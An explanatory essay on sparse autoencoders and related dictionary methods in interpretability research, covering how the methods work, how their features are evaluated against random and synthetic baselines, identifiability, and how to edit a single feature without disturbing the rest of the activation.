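A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations. For an activation $a$, the encoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each dictionary feature, and the decoder adds up the directions $d_j$ in those proportions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W a + b), \qquad \hat a = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise the average of

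$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $a - \hat a$. The second, an L1 penalty weighted by $\lambda$, favours few active features with small strengths. Designers usually fix each $d_j$ at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths in proportion.

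The penalty is needed because a dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so many combinations of directions can give the same activation. In the plane above, the three directions add up to zero, so $2d_1$ is the same vector as $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, and the penalty selects the first version.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Many features in large dictionaries stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent did so without countermeasures, and 7 per cent did so in their largest SAE with them.

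### An example with two missing features

Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the three directions above. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and adds a bias of −0.5, and its decoder has no offset.

| | Activation $2d_1$ | Activation $d_1 + d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | 2, −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
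| Strengths after bias and ReLU | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reconstruction | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

For $2d_1$, the SAE activates the right feature too weakly. For $d_1 + d_2$, it activates no features, although two are present, and the whole activation ends up in the error. So an inactive dictionary feature doesn't establish that the property is absent, even if the dictionary's directions are perfect.

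The error comes from the encoder. Without the bias, the strengths would be (2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The encoder would then detect both features in the second case, but at half strength, because each feature lowers the other's dot product. Optimizing the strengths separately for each activation would work better. For $d_1 + d_2$, the loss is smallest when both strengths are $1 - \lambda$, if $\lambda < 1$.

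Bricken and colleagues knew of these stronger methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it is weak. A method that solves a hard optimisation problem for every activation might recover features that the network can't access. Like the SAE, an MLP uses dot products and ReLUs, so it may miss the same combinations. Whether the SAE's omission is a mistake about the network therefore depends on what the later layers do with $d_1 + d_2$, which we can't determine from the activations alone.

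### What TopK and JumpReLU change

The bias only adds error in this example, but it helps when directions overlap positively. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so one feature at strength 1 makes both neighbours look active at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes these false positives but lowers the active feature's estimated strength to 0.69. The L1 penalty also lowers the estimates. For a single feature of true strength $s$ and estimated strength $z$, the loss $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. This underestimation is called shrinkage.

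*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature. Values above $\theta$ pass through unchanged and the rest become 0. With no bias and a threshold of 0.5, the pentagon's false positives disappear and the true feature's strength stays at 1. The penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it causes no shrinkage. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses the activations close to each threshold to estimate the effect of moving it. JumpReLU still fails to recover $d_1 + d_2$ correctly, because a threshold just above 0.5 drops both features and one just below leaves them at half strength.

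TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keep the $k$ largest values and set the others to 0. They need no sparsity penalty because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. But every activation gets the same number of features, regardless of how much it contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead fixes the average number across a batch, so the number can vary between activations. At an average of 32 active features, this gave a lower reconstruction error than TopK on two language models, but the comparison with JumpReLU was mixed.

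Lower error is not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every activation could reconstruct each one perfectly using a single feature, but would reveal no structure.

### One layer, one dataset, no logits

To apply an SAE to the Vision Transformer, a researcher might run it on a million photographs, record the 768 numbers at the class token after the sixth layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. The logits play no part. If someone replaced every layer after the sixth, the same training run would produce the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output remains available as an independent check. (Some variants, called end-to-end SAEs, do use the model's output in training.)

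The usual loss measures the length of the reconstruction error, regardless of how that error affects the classifier's output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that each average zero. The first is always 10 or −10 and has no effect on the later layers, while the second is always 0.1 or −0.1 and determines the class. An SAE that drops the second number still reconstructs 99.99 per cent of the variance, but loses all the information that determines the class.

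When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10 per cent of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a less strict measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero.

A dictionary is also specific to the dataset it was trained on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. For example, no feature can be active only when some other feature is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but violated them more often as the data differed more from it. A dictionary trained on holiday photographs may therefore describe the same classifier's activations on X-rays poorly.

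### Transcoders and weight decompositions

An SAE describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder approximates what a component does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a transcoder to predict the output of an MLP from the MLP's input $x$, by minimising

$$\Bigl\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - c - \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j(x).$$

The encoder weights for feature $j$ determine which MLP inputs activate the feature, and $d_j$ is what the feature adds to the output. The skip transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) add a linear function of $x$, which improves the fit. Cross-layer transcoders also predict contributions to the outputs of later MLPs.

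*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs with transcoders on an MLP whose output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true vectors was 52.6 per cent higher for the transcoder than for the SAE, and the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower. This is good evidence because the true vectors are known, but the MLP had exactly the form that a transcoder assumes. On the ordinary language models in *Gemma Scope* (2024), with the same number of active features, replacing the MLP with a transcoder damaged predictions more than replacing its output with an SAE's reconstruction.

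A transcoder learns only from a component's inputs and outputs, so the problem of functional equivalence also applies to individual components. If networks A and B, which both return the larger of two numbers, were MLPs inside a larger model, their transcoders would have identical training data. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder's account is hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. Transcoder features may sometimes be more closely connected to the weights than this suggests, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of them are "neurons in disguise".

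Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. Part $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ an activation contains and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the matrix's output. The parts are trained so that only a few matter on any one example, which means that removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Training tests this on the combinations that change the output most. The training objective therefore includes the model's output, unlike that of an ordinary SAE.

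Researchers were using all three approaches in late 2026. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 SAE studies that October, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs to avoid shrinkage. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls SAEs the most common kind of sparse dictionary but uses transcoders in its experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues applied weight decomposition, the newest of the three, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen set of examples.

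### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered directions, called features, without names. To name a feature, researchers usually search a large dataset for the examples that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a description that fits them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes two refinements. One trims each example to a shorter piece that keeps at least half the activation, which removes irrelevant words. The other compares the feature's direction with the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words, and lists the words that the feature would make more likely. This list describes the feature's effects, so it can differ from a description of what activates the feature.

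The strongest examples can make a feature look simpler than it is, because they leave out everything that activates it weakly. Automated scoring, in which a language model uses the description to predict activations on other text, catches some of these errors. But Gao and colleagues found that one such score depended too heavily on recall, the share of the feature's activations that the description covers. A description that covered every "stop" scored highly for a feature that responded only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If only 50 of 1,000 uses of "stop" followed "don't" or "can't", that description would have perfect recall but a precision of 5 per cent.

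Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on near misses, such as "stop" in other phrases. *Zoom In* tested curve-detecting neurons more thoroughly, including by drawing synthetic curves, rotating pictures until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started, and setting weights by hand to rebuild the detectors. A dictionary can have millions of features, and few are tested this thoroughly.

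### Four claims about a feature

Even a well-tested label supports only one of four claims that Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish:

| Claim | What would make it true | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The dictionary finds the variables that generated the activations | Comparison with known variables in synthetic data |
| Meaning | A description predicts when the feature is active or what it affects | New examples, including near misses |
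| Mechanistic faithfulness | The unmodified model uses the feature in the way the explanation describes | Interventions that also check other routes to the output |
| Practical usefulness | The feature helps with a stated task | Comparison with simpler methods on that task |

Low reconstruction error doesn't establish even the first claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic test with 128 known variables, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the variables with $k = 20$ but only 23.4 per cent with $k = 50$, even though a larger $k$ allows more accurate reconstruction.

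A variable that the dictionary recovers may have no meaning that people can state. Elhage and colleagues imagine AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, discovering a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. If the later layers multiply a recovered variable by zero, the model doesn't use it, and editing it won't change the output.

A dictionary can describe activations accurately and still fail on the other three claims. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but scored close to fully trained ones on several tests, so a good score doesn't prove recovery. It doesn't prove use either, since probes in Huang and Chang's counting network could read the number of shapes from image patches whose activations no longer affected the prediction. Usefulness depends on the task. A feature that tracks which language a text is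 in may help to control the language of a model's answers but interfere with a search for documents with the same meaning. Simpler methods may work better even for control. On one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, directions computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for directions from an SAE, though the two methods used different layers.

An intervention on an activation can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three numbers in the activation, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and an output of $h_2 + h_3$. The activation is $(2, 0, 1)$ on example A and $(0, 0, 0)$ on example B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Copying A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ into B changes B's activation to $(1, 1, 0)$. B's output then rises to 1, matching A's, but it comes from $h_2$, which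 was 0 in both original activations.

The edit works, but in the unmodified model the difference between A and B comes entirely from $h_3$, which the edit doesn't change. The chosen direction combines $h_1$, which the output ignores, with $h_2$, which is zero on both examples. If the three numbers are the variables that generated the activations, the direction doesn't recover any of them. The edit would work equally well if nobody could describe what the direction means.

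A feature can also be faithful without recovering a generating variable. Suppose two variables have perpendicular directions, and the classifier's head uses only the sum of their strengths. A dictionary feature that measures this sum is faithful to what the head uses, but it matches neither variable, and the sum may have no simple description. The feature may also be of little use for changing the two variables separately.

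## Whether the learned features are the model's own

Suppose an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations accurately with only a few active features at a time, and people can describe most of those features. This shows that the SAE has found the variables the model works with only if four conditions hold, and researchers have found that each can fail. Accurate reconstruction must imply that the dictionary contains the variables that generated the activations. The descriptions must reflect something the model learned, not patterns that any network would pass on from its input. A second training run must produce much the same dictionary. And a feature whose direction matches a variable must be active when that variable is present.

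### Good reconstruction without recovery

We can check recovery directly only when we know the true variables, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary features and about 20 active at a time, matching the data.

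When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary direction. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

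These percentages give a very rare feature the same weight as a common one. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, and under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9 per cent account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activity. About half of the active features in a typical activation would therefore be ones that even the weaker SAEs had recovered. This is little help to anyone looking for a rare feature, and it doesn't apply to the case where all features were equally common, in which the SAEs also failed.

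Reconstruction can even improve while recovery gets worse, as in the test with 128 known variables that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE with four active features recovered all 22 in each of three training runs. With 13 active features, the reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, but the SAE recovered only 11 per cent of the features on average. Fewer than two features were usually present at once, so the SAE with 13 active features had many left over to reduce the error.

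*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an even worse result. In 24 training runs on artificial data in 64 dimensions, SAEs recovered none of the 50 directions that affected the output. I would not rely on this figure, because it is worse than chance and so more likely reflects how the test worked than what SAEs can do. It stayed at zero even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as recovery, and a few hundred random directions would usually include one that close.

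### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They used activations from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns when to use them.
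- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They ran three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they scored each feature's description by how well a language model could use it to predict that feature's activations. For probing, they trained a probe on the single feature that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. For editing, they tried to change one fact, such as which country the model places Paris in, without changing others, such as the language Parisians speak.

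The headline scores are close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs in interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 in probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
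| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training does improve SAEs. Across all the layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. No single baseline comes close to them on both probing and editing. However, the baselines' high scores should worry users of these tests.

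Both probing and editing involve a search that can make up for a poor dictionary. The Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 features, and if we pick the best one for each property, some will do well by chance. The editing test trains a mask that selects which features to copy from, say, Tokyo to Paris. The mask can combine many features into a useful change even if none of them has anything to do with countries.

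The editing test is also uninformative at the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined, where every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. One of the Llama baselines explained none of the variance and performed at chance level in probing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

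### How random the soft-frozen directions are

The soft-frozen decoder did best at editing, so it matters how much of it is random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If the direction has length 1, the random part has length 0.8 and the learned part can have length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature in the model, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

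Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions can't represent real features, because the probability that a given feature lies within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. But that is the probability that a direction could match the feature exactly, and a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for an encoder to detect a feature or for an edit to change it.

Their follow-up experiment suggests that the learned part of the directions matters for editing. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, and it was 0.56 when the directions were drawn from the same random distribution and kept fixed. The probing scores for these three conditions were similar, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67. The probing result is therefore good evidence that a high probing score doesn't require learned directions, while the editing result mostly shows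 that partly learned directions can work as well as fully learned ones.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay fairly close to their starting directions for much of training. Korznikov and colleagues found that most of one JumpReLU SAE's directions had moved little after a tenth of its training, yet it already explained 82 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore resemble a partly trained SAE more than a random one.

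Randomizing part of a dictionary can also raise its score. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* counts the dictionary features whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a threshold. A trained SAE had 328 of them. Replacing its decoder with random directions lowered the count to 225, but replacing its encoder with random weights raised it to 3,040 because nearly every feature became active. A high count therefore does not show that a dictionary is good.

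The evidence for image models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and compared the images that activated trained SAE features with those that activated random ones. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Another check is to randomise the model and train the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE in a similar way.

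For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, and its scores were near chance. The readable features in random networks therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already consists of many properties that are each present only occasionally, and a random network preserves this structure. If an input vector is $x = Dz$, where most of the strengths in $z$ are zero, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but not the strengths. The second is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. In small experiments, an SAE could reconstruct both word vectors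 and Gaussian noise with fewer active features after they had passed through a random two-layer network. The experiments don't settle which explanation matters more for the language models.

If the first explanation is right, the features the SAE finds in the random network really are in its activations, but they come from the text. A readable feature in a trained network could also come from the text rather than from training.

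The features of random and trained networks differed in a way that the average scores didn't reflect. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we'd expect if they represented more abstract properties. Features for single tokens are easy to describe, so a dictionary full of them can get a high score.

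Heap and colleagues tested only one model family and one text collection, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Other experiments found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer language models by interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A high average score is weak evidence that features reflect learning, but SAE users can strengthen it by running the same test on a copy of their model with random weights.

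### What the benchmarks can rank

A score that can't validate a dictionary might still help researchers choose the better of two. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. He measured how much the scores varied with the random seed, how they changed during training, and, where possible, whether they tracked recovery on artificial data.

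Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. Both delete the dictionary features most associated with some property and measure the effect on a probe. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training progressed, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at its standard setting of 10 deleted features.

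Probing did better. When the task was to detect one true feature in artificial data using one dictionary feature, the ranking of SAEs by probing score had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by recovery. This is consistent with the high probing scores of random dictionaries, because a score can rise with recovery and still be high when recovery is poor. Probing scores can also level off while recovery still varies. With 16 dictionary features, nearly every trained SAE detected the true features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

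Small differences in these scores often mean little. Using an SAE for the same Gemma layer as in the table above, Chanin estimated that two single-run probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise in the test. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by only about 0.03. When Chanin compared four variants of one SAE type, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 were measures of reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5.

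Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or editing against known features, because both tests need real language. The audit therefore doesn't show whether either test tracks feature recovery.

Some researchers defend SAEs by pointing to their practical results. A note accompanying *Methodological disaster zone*, a comic song about the dispute, mentions a paper whose title asserts that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" for steering language models. The paper is a response to AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods had beaten SAEs. Success at steering would be a good reason to use an SAE, but it wouldn't establish that the features are the model's own, since partly random dictionaries can also edit a model's answers.

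### Whether two training runs agree

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random weights can learn different dictionaries. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which repeated runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computation, reconstruction can appear converged while the similarity between runs is within 1.5 per cent of that of random dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

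Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. A method that reliably finds the true variables must meet this condition, because all its runs would find the same ones. But a method could also meet it without finding the true variables, since every run could learn the same wrong ones.

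Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which features are present. Take three directions in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1).$$

The activation $(2, 1)$ equals $2d_1 + d_2$, but it also equals $d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3$. Both decompositions are exact and use two features, so the loss of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ is the same for both. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some of the data.

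A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every vector of strengths $z$ with few nonzero entries, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $\delta$ is less than 1. If two sets of strengths $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero. Applying the condition to $z - z'$ shows that the difference itself must be zero, so the two sets are the same. In the example, the difference is $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$, which isn't zero although $D$ maps it to zero, so the dictionary violates the condition.

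A large dictionary has too many small combinations of features to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for pairs of combinations that occur in the data. They also require low reconstruction error, dense enough data and enough variety in which features occur together. If two features always appeared together, for example, no amount of data could separate them. Their modified SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs and were more consistent between runs.

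*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* guarantees recovery of the true features, but under a much stronger assumption. If features are so rare that two are almost never present at once, no two of their directions have a positive dot product, and the dictionary is large enough, an optimal SAE recovers them exactly. If the dictionary has exactly as many features as the data, this optimal solution is unique up to the order of the features.

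With several features present, recovery can fail, as it did in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart. The paper gives such directions strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and an SAE without a bias returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The SAE causes only part of this loss. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give exactly the same activation, so no decoder or later layer of the network could recover the original strengths from it. The variables that generated an activation may therefore include information that the model no longer has, and a dictionary that misses such information isn't wrong about the model.

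### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes training consistently favours a misleading dictionary. Suppose an image classifier represents "animal" by a direction $p$ and what distinguishes elephants from other animals by a perpendicular direction $c$. Elephants produce the activation $p + c$, and other animals produce $p$.

| | Dictionary $p$ and $c$ | Dictionary $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
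| Active features for another animal | 1 | 1 |
| Active features for an elephant | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength for an elephant | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The second dictionary is just as accurate and sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But its first feature, which seems to mean "animal", is inactive for elephants. Researchers call this absorption, because the more specific feature has absorbed the general one. Under Dorrell's condition, no feature in an optimal dictionary can be active only when some other feature is active. This rules out the first dictionary for the same reason.

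Bal describes earlier work in which Chanin and others found absorption in SAEs trained on large language models. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAEs didn't remove it. Absorption is easy to miss if we judge an animal feature by its strongest examples, because all of them would be animals. To find absorption, we would have to look for animals that fail to activate the feature.

Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary size. A small dictionary may have one feature for animals, while a larger one replaces it with separate features for elephants, dogs and birds. The separate features reduce the reconstruction error because their directions include what distinguishes each kind of animal. Both dictionaries can be accurate at their own level of detail, so the number of features an SAE finds isn't a count of the model's variables.

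### Matched features that never activate

Comparing directions can also mislead, because the decoder contains the directions but the encoder determines when each feature is active. Bal tested the decoder and encoder separately in the toy network with 22 known features. For each known feature, Bal found the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, then presented the known feature alone 500 times. The matched dictionary feature never activated for 17 of the 22 known features in the degraded SAE, which had 13 active features, and for 2 of the 22 in the good SAE, which had four active features.

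The figure of 17 is less alarming than it looks, because the paper identifies only one of the 17 matches as passing the standard threshold, a similarity of 0.90. We wouldn't expect a dictionary feature to activate for a variable it matches poorly. Bal's abstract, however, describes the 17 as up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the threshold. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter control of the computation, 18 of the degraded SAE's 22 matches passed the threshold, and 3 of those 18 never activated. The good SAE again had 2 matches out of 22 that never activated.

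Those two matches had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In each, the toy network stored two features, A and B, in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one direction $d$ for the pair. When A is present, the activation is $d$, its dot product with $d$ is 1, and the dictionary feature activates. When B is present, the activation is $-d$, the dot product is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The SAE has no feature that detects B along this direction. B counts as a nearly perfect match only because the comparison ignores signs. With the sign included, its similarity to $d$ is close to −1. Allowing negative strengths, as Nelson and colleagues do, would let one dictionary feature represent both.

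A researcher can still steer B by setting the dictionary feature's strength to −1 by hand. The decoder then adds $-d$, which is exactly B's direction, and the network's output for B rises. Across five such pairs in the two retrained SAEs, this changed the output for B by 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Removing the dictionary feature while B was present had no effect, because its strength was already 0, so a monitor that relied on this feature would never detect B. The SAE's encoder can never output a negative strength, so the steering result is evidence about the direction and not about the feature's activations.

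Bal also tested a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 topics such as astronomy and beekeeping. Bal wrote eight sentences about each topic and eight not about it, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the topic's direction. Only 7 topics matched a dictionary direction, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of the 7 matched features never activated. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of matched features that never activate runs from below 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

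The small number of matches may be due as much to rough estimates of the topic directions as to gaps in the dictionary. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight topics, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This feature may have several meanings, or the estimated directions may share something unrelated to their topics, such as a style of sentence. Bal recommends running the encoder on examples where the property is present, and checking that the matched feature activates, before using that feature as a monitor. This check takes one encoder pass and would have caught all five opposite pairs.

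## How to show that a feature takes part in the computation

A classifier might not use a dictionary feature even if the feature has a sensible label and activates when it should. Suppose an SAE for an image classifier contains a feature labelled "sky", and someone claims that the classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. The table lists four kinds of evidence for this claim, from weakest to strongest.

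| Evidence | Observation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The sky feature is active on pictures of aeroplanes | The encoder detects the direction in these activations |
| Prediction | The feature's strength predicts the label on new pictures | The feature carries information about the label |
| Effect | Removing the feature lowers the aeroplane logit | Later layers respond to a change along this direction |
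| Pathway | The effect runs through the later steps that the explanation names, and the unedited classifier takes those steps too | The classifier uses the feature in the proposed way |

### Activity and prediction

Checking whether a feature is active takes one encoder pass. It is worth doing because some well-matched features never activate for the property they match, but an active feature may still have little effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that stand for a single token and its variants. In one family of SAEs, all 2,872 such features were active on their token at least once, but removing the feature changed the model's logit for that token by more than 0.1 in only 69.7 per cent of cases.

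A feature can also predict the label without affecting the output, just as a probe can read information that later layers ignore. Probes trained on SAE features often predict labels well, but this alone doesn't show that the features helped. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison by Kantamneni and others, who also trained ordinary probes on the original activations. SAE probes that pooled information from all the tokens of a text had seemed to do better. Their advantage shrank when the comparison included ordinary probes that could also pool over tokens, using attention, so part of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

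Both kinds of probe are separate from the language model, so their performance doesn't affect how the model computes its output. Even if the SAE probe performed clearly better, that would show only that its features are a convenient form of the information. Testing whether later layers use that information requires changing it and measuring the effect on the model's output.

### Editing one feature and nothing else

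The obvious way to edit a feature is to encode the activation $h$, change the strengths from $z$ to $z'$, and give the later layers the decoder's output in place of $h$. This mixes two effects, because the decoder's output also lacks the reconstruction error. An error-preserving edit adds the error back:

$$h' = (c + Dz') + (h - c - Dz) = h + D(z' - z).$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $c$ is the decoder's offset. If no strength changes, $h'$ equals $h$ and the model runs exactly as before.

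In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, the SAE gave feature 1 a strength of 1.5 for the activation $2d_1$ and left all three features inactive for $d_1 + d_2$. Removing feature 1 gives these results:

| | Activation $2d_1$ | Activation $d_1 + d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Decoder's output, nothing removed | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
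| Feature 1 removed, error dropped | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Feature 1 removed, error kept | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

Suppose a logit equals the first number. For $2d_1$, using the decoder's output lowers the logit by 2, of which 1.5 comes from removing the feature and 0.5 from dropping the error. For $d_1 + d_2$, using the decoder's output lowers the logit by 0.5 even though feature 1 was inactive. The error-preserving edit correctly changes nothing in that case.

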